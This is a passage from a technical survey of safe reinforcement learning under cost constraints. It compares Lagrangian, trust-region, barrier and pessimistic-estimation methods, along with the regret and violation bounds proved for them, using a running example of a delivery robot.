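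Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the regret and the total excess of their algorithm grow roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. If the run is 100 times as long, the bound on the total excess grows about tenfold, so the bound on the average excess per step falls to about a tenth. Their algorithm is the first computationally efficient one with such a guarantee for a broad class of finite environments, but the guarantee is much weaker than an almost-sure budget because the agent may exceed the limit for a while and make up for it later. The agent must also be given the rewards and costs in advance, along with how far below the limit some policy can stay. In ten runs of 32,000 steps on a small test problem, the algorithm had lower regret and less excess than an earlier method that adjusts a penalty on cost.

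The proof needs a very large table, since the excess can take about four million values for 10,000 steps, and the computing time grows in proportion to $T^{5/2}$. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025), which adds a remaining budget to the state for environments with uncertain transition probabilities, also notes that the computation depends on the size of the enlarged state space. The amount of data needed doesn't have to grow as fast. In Yu and colleagues' method, the agent can calculate exactly how each action changes the excess, so every visit to a state improves its estimate of what happens next, whatever the excess was. In Sauté RL, the remaining budget is an ordinary input to the neural networks, which have to learn its effect from experience. Sootla and colleagues suggest using the budget's recursion to save data when the cost function is known, but they did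 not try it.

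## How do policy updates keep the expected cost near its limit?

Most methods that train neural networks under a trajectory budget limit only the average cost per trajectory, $J_c(\pi)\le d$. They are model-free, meaning they improve the policy directly from trajectories without estimating transition probabilities. In each round of training, the algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of trajectories, estimates its average reward and cost, and slightly changes the network's parameters $\theta$. It has to choose this change before it can measure the new policy's cost.

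### Adjusting a price

Lagrangian methods solve the dual problem by trial and error, training the policy and adjusting $\lambda$, the price per unit of cost, in turn. After each round, the algorithm raises the price if the policy cost too much and lowers it if the policy cost too little:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\kappa\,(J_c(\pi_\theta)-d)\big)$$

Here $\kappa$ is a step size. The policy then trains for another round with $r-\lambda c$ as its reward. Any ordinary algorithm can do this, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much one update can change the probability of an action.

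The weakness of this scheme is delay. Suppose each extra touch per delivery saves the robot enough time to earn 1 unit of reward, so the right penalty per touch is 1. Suppose one round of training at penalty $\lambda$ changes the average number of touches by $5(1-\lambda)$. The budget is 5, $\kappa$ is 0.2 and the penalty starts at 0.

| Round | Touches per delivery | Price after the round | Resulting change in touches |
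|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | +5 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | −5 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | −5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| 7 | 5 | 0 | +5 |

In round 2 the robot is at twice its budget, but the penalty weight has only reached 1, just enough to stop the touches from increasing, not to reduce them. By round 4 the robot is back at 5 touches. The weight is now 2, so the touches keep falling to zero, and then the cycle starts again. A smaller step size makes the overshoot worse. With $\kappa=0.05$, the robot reaches about 15 touches before the weight is large enough to stop the increase.

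The average over the cycle is exactly 5, although the robot spends a third of its time at double the limit. In *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) criticise guarantees on the average violation because they allow such overshoots.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reduce the oscillation with a controller like the one that Simmer uses for its budget. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. In the version that Gao and colleagues use, the price after round $k$ is

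$$\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,e_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\partial_k\big)$$

where $e_k=J_c(\pi_k)-d$ is the current excess, $I_k=\max(0,\,I_{k-1}+e_k)$ is the accumulated excess, and $\partial_k=\max(0,\,J_c(\pi_k)-J_c(\pi_{k-1}))$ is the latest increase in cost. The ordinary multiplier has only the middle term. If the designer adds a proportional term with $K_P=0.2$ to the example, the price in round 2 is 2 instead of 1. The robot is back at 5 touches in round 3, the price drops to 1, and both stay there. The derivative term raises the price as soon as the cost starts to climb, even if it is still below the limit, and ignores decreases.

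These settings suit this imaginary robot perfectly, but the first overshoot remains because the controller reacts to costs the robot has already incurred. A real network responds less regularly. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the PID method exceeded its limit on a running task with a simulated two-legged cheetah. Mani and colleagues found that the method's balance between reward and cost also depends on the penalty weight at the start of training.

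### Limiting the size of each update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel introduced in 2017, tries to predict the cost of a new policy before running it. The prediction uses the cost advantage

$$A_c^\pi(s,a)=Q_c^\pi(s,a)-V_c^\pi(s)$$

where $Q_c^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected future cost if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage is the extra cost of taking $a$ once instead of following $\pi$. If hurrying through a doorway leads to 3 touches on average over the rest of the delivery, and the robot's usual behaviour there leads to 2, hurrying has an advantage of 1.

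Now suppose the robot follows a new policy $\pi'$, and somebody adds up the old policy's advantages along the way. On average, each one equals $c_t+\gamma V_c^\pi(s_{t+1})-V_c^\pi(s_t)$. In the discounted sum, the values of neighbouring steps cancel, which leaves the new policy's total cost minus $V_c^\pi(s_0)$. Averaging over trajectories gives an exact formula:

$$J_c(\pi')=J_c(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu_{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^\pi(s,a)\big]$$

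Here $\nu_{\pi'}(s)$ is the share of discounted visits that the new policy makes to state $s$. The algorithm doesn't know these shares, because all its trajectories come from the old policy. CPO therefore replaces them with the old ones and requires

$$J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d$$

The recorded actions also come from the old policy, but this is easy to correct. If the new policy is twice as likely to hurry through a doorway, each recorded case of hurrying there counts double.

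The substitution works only if the two policies visit similar states. CPO therefore confines each update to a trust region, in which the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities is at most $\varphi$. For a steering command drawn from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, $\varphi=0.01$ lets the mean move by about 0.14 standard deviations. Within this region, the algorithm uses linear approximations of reward and cost to look for the best update that meets the constraint. If none exists, it takes a recovery step that ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as possible.

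The worst case follows from three inequalities. The error in the predicted cost is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the total difference between the old and new shares of visits, times the largest expected advantage in any state,

$$\epsilon_c=\max_s\Big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{k+1}}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\Big|$$

The difference in visits is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average difference in action probabilities, since a changed action can lead the agent to different states for the rest of the trajectory. Finally, the average difference in action probabilities is at most $\sqrt{\varphi/2}$. Multiplying the three gives

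$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Gao and colleagues use $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varphi=0.01$. If $\epsilon_c=1$, the possible excess is $0.1414\times0.99/0.0001$, or about 1,400. That is too large to be useful for a budget of 25, since no policy can have a discounted cost above 100 if no step costs more than 1. The excess grows with the square root of $\varphi$, so reducing the excess to 1 would take a trust region about two million times smaller. This somewhat overstates the reduction needed, because $\epsilon_c$ also tends to shrink when the policy changes less. But the bound still can't certify the updates used in practice, and it assumes exact cost estimates. The case for CPO therefore depends on experiments, and their results are mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it exceeded a limit of 25 on a navigation task with a simulated car.

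Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* that CPO is too strict early in training. A robot that avoids all obstacles from the start may settle on a long detour and never discover the direct route between them. Their version gives the policy an extra budget for unsafe moves at first and gradually withdraws it. This is the opposite of Simmer, which starts with a smaller budget than the real one. They report higher rewards for the same final limit. However, the extra budget permits the most harm when the agent knows least, so the method makes sense only where accidents during training do little harm.

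### Pushing back before the limit

A Lagrangian method with an ordinary multiplier does not penalize cost until the policy has exceeded its limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this abrupt change makes training unstable near the limit. Their method, IP3O, gives the policy a small bonus for being below the limit and turns the bonus smoothly into a penalty above it. In the simplest version, if $x$ is the expected cost minus the limit, the penalty is proportional to $x$ when $x$ is positive and to $e^x-1$ when $x$ is negative. The bonus levels off as the cost falls, so the policy gains little by being far more cautious than necessary.

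The bonus creates a safety margin. Suppose each unit of cost adds 1 unit of reward and the penalty has a weight of 2. If $x$ is the cost minus the limit, the policy gains by increasing its cost as long as $2e^x<1$, so it stops 0.69 units below the limit. The margin depends on the weight, which the designer must choose in advance.

A log barrier pushes back much harder. It adds the logarithm of the unspent expected budget to the objective:

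$$J_r(\pi_\theta)+\eta\,\log\big(d-J_c(\pi_\theta)\big)$$

The gradient of this objective penalizes each unit of cost by $\eta/(d-J_c)$. With a limit of 5 touches per delivery and $\eta=0.5$, the penalty is 0.25 at three touches, 1 at 4.5 and 5 at 4.9. It is computed from the current cost, so it doesn't lag as a multiplier does, and it grows without bound as the policy approaches the limit. If each additional touch earns 1 unit of reward, the robot settles at 4.5 touches and earns half a unit less than it would at the limit. A smaller $\eta$ loses less reward but brings the policy closer to the limit.

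The barrier protects the policy only if no update jumps across it. Ni and Kamgarpour therefore use the data to estimate cautiously how far the expected cost is below its limit and how fast it could rise in the direction of the update, then take a step small enough to stay within the limit. They prove that, with high probability, every policy during training meets the limit on expected cost and the last one is nearly optimal. The agent doesn't need a simulator that can start from arbitrary states, but it needs an initial policy that is safely below the limit. The proof also assumes that near the limit there is always some change to the parameters that lowers the cost at a minimum rate. Without this assumption, the policy could get so close to the limit that safe updates would require extremely accurate estimates.

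The guarantee increases the amount of data needed. The number of trajectories needed to estimate the barrier's gradient grows with the inverse fourth power of the distance between the expected cost and its limit, so halving that distance takes 16 times as many trajectories. For a final policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, the total number of samples grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data. A comparable method that guarantees only zero average violation needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

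For one constraint, the full upper bound on the number of samples contains a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-22}$, which is $10^{44}$ at $\gamma=0.99$. Real problems may need far fewer. In a small grid world, the method found a good policy with fewer samples than an alternative that guarantees safety only for the final policy. It also stayed within its limits without manual tuning, while two competing methods did so only after Ni and Kamgarpour tuned the step sizes by hand.

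### Robust safe gradient flow

A barrier discourages the policy from approaching the limit, even when the best policy lies exactly on it. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend a method called robust safe gradient flow, which limits how fast the policy may approach instead. Let $g(\theta)=J_c(\pi_\theta)-d$ be the excess over the budget, which is negative for a safe policy. Each round solves a small optimisation problem for the direction $\xi$ of the update:

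$$\begin{aligned}
\xi_t=\arg\min_{\xi}\quad & \tfrac12\,\big\|\xi-\nabla J_r(\theta_t)\big\|^2\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \alpha\,g(\theta_t)+\nabla g(\theta_t)^{\top}\xi+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2\le 0
\end{aligned}$$

The algorithm then sets $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+h\,\xi_t$, where $h$ is the step size. The first line selects the direction closest to the one that raises reward fastest. The second line limits how fast the cost may rise. With two touches of budget left and $\alpha=0.5$, the cost may rise at a rate of just under 1. At the limit it may not rise, and above the limit it must fall. The term with $\beta$ restricts long steps more tightly, because the gradient predicts their cost less accurately. With exact gradients and a small enough step size, a policy that starts safe stays safe after every update.

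A learning agent has only estimates. Mestres and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions and if the problem above has a solution in every round, the following holds with high probability for all of the first $K$ updates:

$$g(\theta_t)\le(1-\alpha h)^t\,g(\theta_0)+\big[1-(1-\alpha h)^t\big]\,\bar c$$

An unsafe start wears off exponentially. With $\alpha h=0.1$, an initial excess of 10 touches contributes only 1.2 after 20 updates. The remainder depends on the quality of the estimates:

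$$\bar c=b+\varepsilon+\frac{(\sqrt{p}\,b'+\varepsilon)^2}{2\alpha(\beta-Lh)}$$

Here $b$ is the systematic error of the cost estimate, $b'$ that of each entry of its gradient, $p$ the number of parameters, $L$ a smoothness constant and $\varepsilon$ the random sampling error. More trajectories reduce $\varepsilon$ but not the systematic errors, and for a network with 10,000 parameters, the formula multiplies $b'$ by 100 and then squares the result. The probability of failure adds up over the updates. A designer who knows $\bar c$ can lower the budget by $\bar c$ so that the policy meets the original limit.

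The method also accepts chance constraints, such as a limit on the probability of a collision. But in their experiments, Mestres and colleagues found that learning tended to stall with this constraint, possibly because each trajectory yields only a single yes or no. They instead limited the expected discounted number of unsafe steps and added a small incentive to keep away from the edge of the safe region. The undiscounted version of this limit guarantees the chance constraint by the union bound, but the discounted version can be much weaker. For episodes of 500 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a budget meant to limit the chance of a violation to 1% guarantees only that it is at most about 30%.

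The main tests used the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. In simulated episodes of ten seconds, it learned to walk with its base at least 0.67 metres above the ground, its body within set angles and its centre of pressure between its feet. Separate policies learned to squat without the base dropping below 0.4 metres, and to crawl with base and head no higher than 0.2 metres. On walking, the method eventually earned about as much reward as plain PPO, with far fewer violations. On squatting, it was safer and earned more reward than CPO, and it was safer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier while earning about the same. PPO with a fixed penalty did equally well once the penalty was tuned, but the right penalty differs a lot from task to task.

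A small Crazyflie drone learned to fly to a target that moved every five seconds, while some obstacles drifted and others came straight at it. Its violation rate stayed low throughout training, and its return was similar to that of PPO with safety penalties. The policies then worked on the physical robots without further training, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. All the learning took place in simulation, so these tests don't show that the physical robots could have learned safely.

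Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't meet several conditions of the proofs. The number of trajectories per update is too small, and the step sizes break the required limit. The estimates rely on learned critics and other shortcuts whose systematic errors nobody has bounded tightly. For crawling, the height limit started at 0.3 metres and fell during training, but the analysis doesn't cover a changing limit.

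The experiments used far fewer trajectories than the formula requires. For 10,000 parameters, gradient entries of at most 1, a sampling error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.1% per update, it requires about 3.5 billion trajectories before each update. The policies were much safer in practice than the theory guarantees, so the proof seems to explain only part of why the update rule works.

### Remembering where the danger was

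All these methods fail if the cost estimates are too low. Gao and colleagues compared the cost estimates from CPO and the PID method with the average cost over 1,000 episodes of the same policies. Both methods consistently underestimated the cost during training.

One cause of underestimated costs is that an algorithm that selects actions with low estimated costs tends to select actions whose costs are underestimated. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower estimate is 8 in three cases out of four, so it averages 9. The update then carries this error into the estimates for the states that lead to this choice.

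Gao and colleagues' method, memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation (MICE), keeps a memory of states in which recent policies incurred a cost. It adds an artificial cost to states that resemble them:

$$c^I(s)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{0.001}{\ell_i^2+0.001}}$$

where $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_{10}$ are the distances from $s$ to the ten most similar states in memory, after a random projection has compressed them. An identical state contributes 1 to the sum and a state at a distance of 0.1 contributes 0.09, so the extra cost is concentrated close to past accidents. A weight on the extra cost increases when the critic underestimates and decreases when it overestimates. The weight also fades over training, so that the estimates can converge to the true costs.

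MICE works with either CPO or the PID multiplier. In the CPO version, the worst-case bound falls by the total extra cost expected under the new policy. The term of about 1,400 remains, so this reduction hardly matters for a budget of 25, and it disappears as the weight fades. Better evidence comes from experiments on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with speed limits, each with a budget of 25, ten million training steps and six runs per method. On the navigation tasks, MICE exceeded the budget less than the PID method did, with similar or higher reward. On the running tasks, its average cost stayed within budget throughout training. Sauté RL and Simmer were about as safe on those tasks but earned less reward.

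General caution alone doesn't explain the benefit. When Gao and colleagues replaced the memory with a constant extra cost, the reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. They also trained two critics and used the higher estimate, which reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it.

The memory can only contain accidents that have already happened, so the agent has no protection on its first visit to a dangerous region. For applications such as self-driving cars, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from recorded data before training starts.

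### When the budget is zero

Some harms are so serious that the only sensible cost limit is zero. A zero limit causes problems for both Lagrangian methods and CPO (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025, *SB-TRPO*). An ordinary Lagrange multiplier decreases only when the expected cost is below the limit. Costs are never negative, so with a limit of zero the multiplier can never decrease. If it starts too low, the policy stays unsafe for a long time, and if it gets too high, it stays there.

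CPO's recovery step can prevent it from reaching the best policy, because the step reduces cost without taking reward into account. Suppose the robot can reach a valuable delivery point only through the canteen, where at first it weaves between the tables about half the time and barges through them the other half. The best policy is to enter the canteen and always weave, but the fastest way to reduce cost right now may be to stop entering. Wagner and colleagues construct a two-state example in which CPO's idealised update never again increases the probability of entering, so its reward never reaches the optimum.

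Wagner and colleagues instead require each update to maximise reward while achieving at least a fraction $\beta$ of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region. With $\beta=1$, the rule is essentially CPO. With a smaller $\beta$, the robot can learn to weave while it still enters the canteen. They prove that for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, exact updates in a finite environment converge to the lowest possible cost and to the best reward available at that cost.

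In practice, SB-TRPO computes one step solely to raise reward and another solely to lower cost, then mixes them. Suppose the reward step would add 1 touch per delivery, the cost step would remove 2, and $\beta=0.75$. The update then has to remove $0.75\times2=1.5$ touches. Weighting the cost step by $\tfrac56$ and the reward step by $\tfrac16$ does this exactly, since $-2\times\tfrac56+1\times\tfrac16=-1.5$. The proof for the mixed step is weaker. It shows that cost falls if the step is small enough, and that reward doesn't fall if the cost step doesn't conflict with the reward.

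Wagner and colleagues compared the method with ten others on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using a cost limit of zero, 20 million training steps and five runs each. Each cell below gives the share of episodes without any cost, then the average reward, counting episodes with a cost as 0.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO with a multiplier | PPO with a PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 | 81%, 11 | 91%, 0.96 |
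| Car Push | 71%, 0.38 | 93%, −1.3 | 89%, −0.19 | 72%, −0.71 |
| Point Goal | 68%, 1.6 | 86%, −1.3 | 79%, 0.09 | 81%, −1.8 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100%, 860 | 100%, 880 | 60%, 72 | 84%, 860 |

CPO builds on trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an unconstrained algorithm. SB-TRPO works as intended, in that it earns a useful reward on tasks where CPO is safe mainly because it achieves nothing. However, it doesn't meet the constraint. On Point Goal, about a third of its episodes still contained a violation, and the average cost was 18 per episode, about twice CPO's. On Hopper Velocity, where a one-legged robot has to respect a speed limit, CPO did as well as SB-TRPO.

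The update directions support the explanation. On Car Circle, most of CPO's updates were at right angles to the direction of higher reward or pointed away from it, as expected during recovery steps. Most of SB-TRPO's were 60 to 70 degrees from that direction, so they raised reward while reducing cost. Changing $\beta$ between 0.6 and 0.9 traded safety against reward almost linearly.

Wagner and colleagues focus on the safety of the final policy and assume that training happens in a simulator. They also recommend additional safeguards when the policy is in use. They suspect that rare cost signals and noisy gradients limit every method's performance on the harder tasks, and a better update rule would not solve either problem.

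### Learning from a slightly worse policy

MICE makes the cost estimates more pessimistic, while SHAPO, Mani and colleagues' method, computes each update as if the policy were somewhat worse than it appears.

The algorithm first takes a short step from the current parameters in the direction that reduces $J_r-\lambda J_c$ fastest. It then computes how to improve the policy at these worse parameters and applies that improvement to the original policy. Mani and colleagues show that, if uncertainty about the parameters follows a normal distribution, the worse parameters are the most likely ones among those that perform below a chosen percentile.

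The effect is strongest for rare actions. Suppose an action is three standard deviations from the policy's average and has an advantage of −10 because it is dangerous. An ordinary update pushes the policy away from it with a strength of 30. In Mani and colleagues' simplified analysis, SHAPO with a short step of 0.1 standard deviations pushes with a strength of 39. If the action's advantage is +10 instead, the ordinary update pulls the policy towards it with a strength of 30, and SHAPO with a strength of 23. One bad experience with an unusual action therefore changes the policy more than one good experience. The setting that most often worked best in their experiments corresponds to a much shorter step of about 0.014 standard deviations, which gives a push of 31 and a pull of 29.

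SHAPO can modify most algorithms that learn from their own recent trajectories. Mani and colleagues added it to CPO, the PID method, Sauté RL and a method that alternates between raising reward and reducing cost. They tested it on two navigation tasks with a cost budget of 10, and on two tasks in which simulated robots had to run without falling. Across the tasks, SHAPO improved safety, reward or both. Sauté RL already had the lowest cost on one navigation task, and SHAPO reduced it further without lowering the reward. In the running tasks, SHAPO also lowered the cost of the worst episodes, which earlier corrections to the average cost had not reliably done.

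These comparisons have five runs per method and slightly favour SHAPO. Mani and colleagues kept the published settings of the original algorithms and tuned only the two that SHAPO adds. The short step in the wrong direction makes no difference if it is too small and destabilises training if it is too large. Training on one navigation task took 100 minutes with SHAPO instead of 85.

Pessimism about the policy also mattered more than a similar correction to the critic. When Mani and colleagues perturbed only the critic, safety did not improve and the cost sometimes rose. The critic's training error penalizes overestimates and underestimates of cost equally, so perturbing the critic doesn't make the agent more cautious. SHAPO has no proven bound on violations, and a policy whose cost starts far above the limit will still do damage before the updates bring it down.

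## What can be proved about violations while the agent learns?

The guarantees for neural networks are either loose or require enormous amounts of data. Tighter guarantees exist for environments with few enough states and actions to list. In these environments, the agent can count how often it has tried each action in each state and use those counts to bound the error in its estimates.

### Regret and three ways to count violations

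Suppose an agent runs $K$ episodes of $H$ steps and follows policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$. Its regret is the total expected reward it loses compared with an agent that follows the best safe policy $\pi^*$ from the start:

$$R(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_k)\big)$$

Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of episodes $K$, in which case the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Regret can also go down, because a policy that breaks the budget may earn more than the best safe one.

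There are three ways to count violations of the budget $d$. The net violation lets cautious episodes make up for unsafe ones, while the summed violation ignores episodes under the limit:

$$\text{net}=\sum_{k}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big),\qquad \text{summed}=\sum_{k}\max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)$$

The strictest standard allows no violation at all, so $J_c(\pi_k)\le d$ must hold in every episode.

Suppose the budget is 25 and the expected cost alternates between 35 and 15 for 1,000 episodes. The net violation is zero, but half the episodes exceed the budget, and their violations add up to 5,000. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that such an agent may also have zero regret if the extra reward from its unsafe episodes offsets the reward lost in the cautious ones.

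A small summed violation limits the number of bad episodes, but a small net violation does not. If the summed violation is 1,000 after a million episodes, at most 1,000 episodes exceeded the budget by 1 or more, and at most 100 exceeded it by 10 or more.

### Optimistic exploration

Many learning algorithms for finite environments plan with the most favorable values consistent with the data, so the agent either does well or learns something from falling short. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2020) uses a two-state example to show why such an agent must consider the cost limit as well as the reward. Each step in state 2 has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the agent leaves state 2 half the time. In state 1, one action leads to state 2 with probability 0.75, say, and the other with probability 0.5. An agent that is optimistic about reward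 alone settles on the first action and spends 60% of its time in state 2, so its long-run average cost is 0.6 and it permanently exceeds a limit of 0.55.

Before each episode, the algorithm OptCMDP, by Efroni and colleagues, constructs the set of environments consistent with the data so far. It then solves an enlarged linear program for the policy and environment in that set with the best reward within the budget. With high probability the set includes the true environment, so the program has a solution if a safe policy exists, and its value is at least as high as the true optimum.

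Any shortfall in reward or excess in cost must then come from errors in the estimates. After $n$ tries of an action, the error is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and these errors add up to about $2\sqrt n$. Both the regret and the summed violation are therefore at most about

$$H^2S\sqrt{AK}$$

for $S$ states and $A$ actions, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The average violation per episode tends to zero, but the agent is also optimistic about cost, so it tries risky actions until it has evidence against them.

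Singh and colleagues prove weaker bounds for an agent that never resets. Its regret and net excess cost over $T$ steps both grow at most as $T^{2/3}$. They also show that a designer can reduce the excess in one cost by accepting more regret or a larger excess in the other costs.

### Lagrangian methods without cancellation

Efroni and colleagues also analysed two Lagrangian algorithms, which avoid the large linear program by adjusting a penalty on cost. They could bound only the net violation for these algorithms, because the policies oscillate around the limit and only their average converges. They left open whether a stronger guarantee was possible.

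Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a first answer with the OptAug-CMDP algorithm. It replaces the fixed penalty $\lambda$ with one that rises with the planned excess. If a policy would exceed the budget by $x$, its penalty per unit of cost is $\max(0,\lambda+\eta x)$, where $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose each extra touch earns the delivery robot 1 unit of reward, $\eta$ is 0.2 and $\lambda$ starts at 0. In the first round, the robot exceeds its budget by 5 touches, the point at which the penalty reaches 1, and the algorithm raises $\lambda$ to 1. In the second round, the penalty is already 1 at the limit, so the robot stops there. An ordinary multiplier with the same step size would overshoot and cycle.

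OptAug-CMDP needs a known policy that stays strictly below the limit, which it runs for a while before exploring. Its planning step also takes a lot of computation. In 2024, Müller and colleagues removed the need for a known safe policy by adding two terms that damp the oscillation. One rewards randomness in the policy's actions, and the other keeps the Lagrange multiplier from moving too far. In small test environments, the summed violation grew sublinearly with these terms but not without them. However, the proven rate is slow.

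*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) adds a safety margin that starts large and shrinks as the agent learns. The total violation counts only costs over the limit, so episodes under the limit don't offset the others, and the margin must be large when the errors are. Suppose the errors in four successive episodes would push the cost 8, 4, 2 and 1 over the limit. A constant margin of 4 makes the net violation negative, but the first episode still exceeds the limit by 4. The paper's algorithm, FlexDOME, therefore reduces the margin no faster than the errors shrink. Its total violation is nearly constant, growing at most logarithmically as the agent learns.

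| Algorithm | Known safe policy | Growth of regret | Growth of summed violation | Regret after 100 times as many episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptAug-CMDP (2023) | needed | $K^{1/2}$ | $K^{1/2}$ | 10 times as much |
| Müller and colleagues' 2024 method | not needed | $K^{0.93}$ | $K^{0.93}$ | 72 times |
| CPD-PO and OMDPD (2025) | not needed | $K^{1/2}$ | $K^{1/2}$ | 10 times |
| FlexDOME (2026) | not needed | $K^{5/6}$ | nearly constant | 46 times |

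FlexDOME trades learning speed for low violations. It also needs as input how far below the limit the safest policies can stay, but not the policies themselves.

*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) drops the assumption that some policy stays strictly below the limit, and proves that violations grow no faster than $\sqrt K$. The bound is little help early in learning because its constants are large. With 100 states, four actions, one constraint and $\delta=0.01$, it exceeds the worst possible violation until the agent has completed about 17 billion episodes. The real violations may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't rule out a very unsafe start.

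### DOPE

Some algorithms prevent violations from the first episode onward by using optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) does this for an agent that knows the transition probabilities and has to learn only rewards and costs. The agent's regret grows as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ steps. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) covers the harder case in which the agent also has to learn the transition probabilities. The agent starts with a backup policy $\pi_b$ and knows its expected cost $d_b$, which is below $d$. The difference $d-d_b$ is the policy's slack.

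The algorithm first computes a confidence interval for every reward, cost and transition probability. Suppose the robot has hurried through a doorway 400 times and touched something on 40 of those passes, so its estimated cost there is 0.1. With 100 states, four actions, ten steps, 100,000 episodes and $\delta=0.01$, the interval extends 0.36 on either side of this estimate. It is this wide because all the intervals must hold at once, for every state, action, step and episode. After 40,000 passes it would extend only 0.036.

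Next, DOPE replaces each estimated cost $\hat c$ with a pessimistic one:

$$\bar c(s,a)=\hat c(s,a)+\beta(s,a)+H\,\beta^{p}(s,a)$$

Here $\beta$ is the half-width of the interval for the cost, and $\beta^p$ is the sum of the half-widths for the transition probabilities. The factor $H$ is there because an action that leads somewhere unexpected could cost up to 1 at each remaining step. In the doorway example, the first two terms alone raise the cost from 0.1 to 0.46.

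Pessimism on its own would keep the robot away from everything it hasn't tried, so DOPE also adds a bonus to the reward:

$$\bar r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\frac{3H}{d-d_b}\,\beta(s,a)+\frac{H^2}{d-d_b}\,\beta^{p}(s,a)$$

With a slack of 4, the first bonus term for the doorway is 2.7, although the reward for a single step is at most 1. The bonus has to be large because pessimistic cost estimates can put even the best safe policy over the budget. If that policy's estimated cost is 1 over, the agent could bring the estimate down to the budget by following the backup policy a fifth of the time, but this might lose up to a fifth of the reward. The bonus makes up for such losses, which grow as the slack shrinks.

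Finally, DOPE looks for the policy and the plausible environment that together give the highest $\bar r$ while keeping the total of $\bar c$ within $d$. Choosing the environment this way is a second kind of optimism, and it is risky because a policy that is safe in a favourable environment may be unsafe in the real one. Bura and colleagues prove that the term $H\beta^p$ in the cost is large enough to cover the difference.

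Early in training, the intervals are so wide that no policy may pass the pessimistic test, not even the backup policy. DOPE therefore follows the backup policy for a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{S^2AH^4}{(d-d_b)^2}$$

These episodes only have to narrow the intervals along the backup policy's own path, not across the whole environment, until that policy passes the test. The bonuses then lead the agent to explore further. For a delivery robot with 10,000 positions, four commands, 1,000 steps and a slack of five touches, the formula gives 16 billion billion deliveries even without its constants. The theory is therefore practical only for small problems.

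With probability at least $1-5\delta$, every policy that DOPE uses has an expected cost within the budget. Its regret, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, is at most

$$\frac{H^3S\sqrt{AK}}{d-d_b}$$

Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with earlier algorithms on small test problems. In one, a wireless station has to keep a video playing but may use its fast service for an average of at most five of the ten steps in an episode. OptCMDP learned fastest but violated the limit substantially. DOPE and OptPess-LP, an earlier algorithm with the same kind of guarantee, never violated it. However, OptPess-LP kept using its backup policy for so long that its regret was still growing linearly with the number of episodes when DOPE's had begun to level off. Less cautious backup policies lowered DOPE's regret only slightly.

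*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) fixes a small gap in DOPE's proof. The proof requires that the penalty for uncertainty never grow as data accumulate, but the original penalty sometimes can. A slightly larger penalty solves the problem. The paper's own algorithm, DOPE+, uses the fact that errors at different steps partly average out over an episode, which lowers the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt H$. If the slack is a fixed share of the episode length, the bound becomes $H^{1.5}S\sqrt{AK}$. No algorithm can guarantee regret below about $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAK}$, even without a budget, so the two bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt S$, which is ten for an environment with 100 states.

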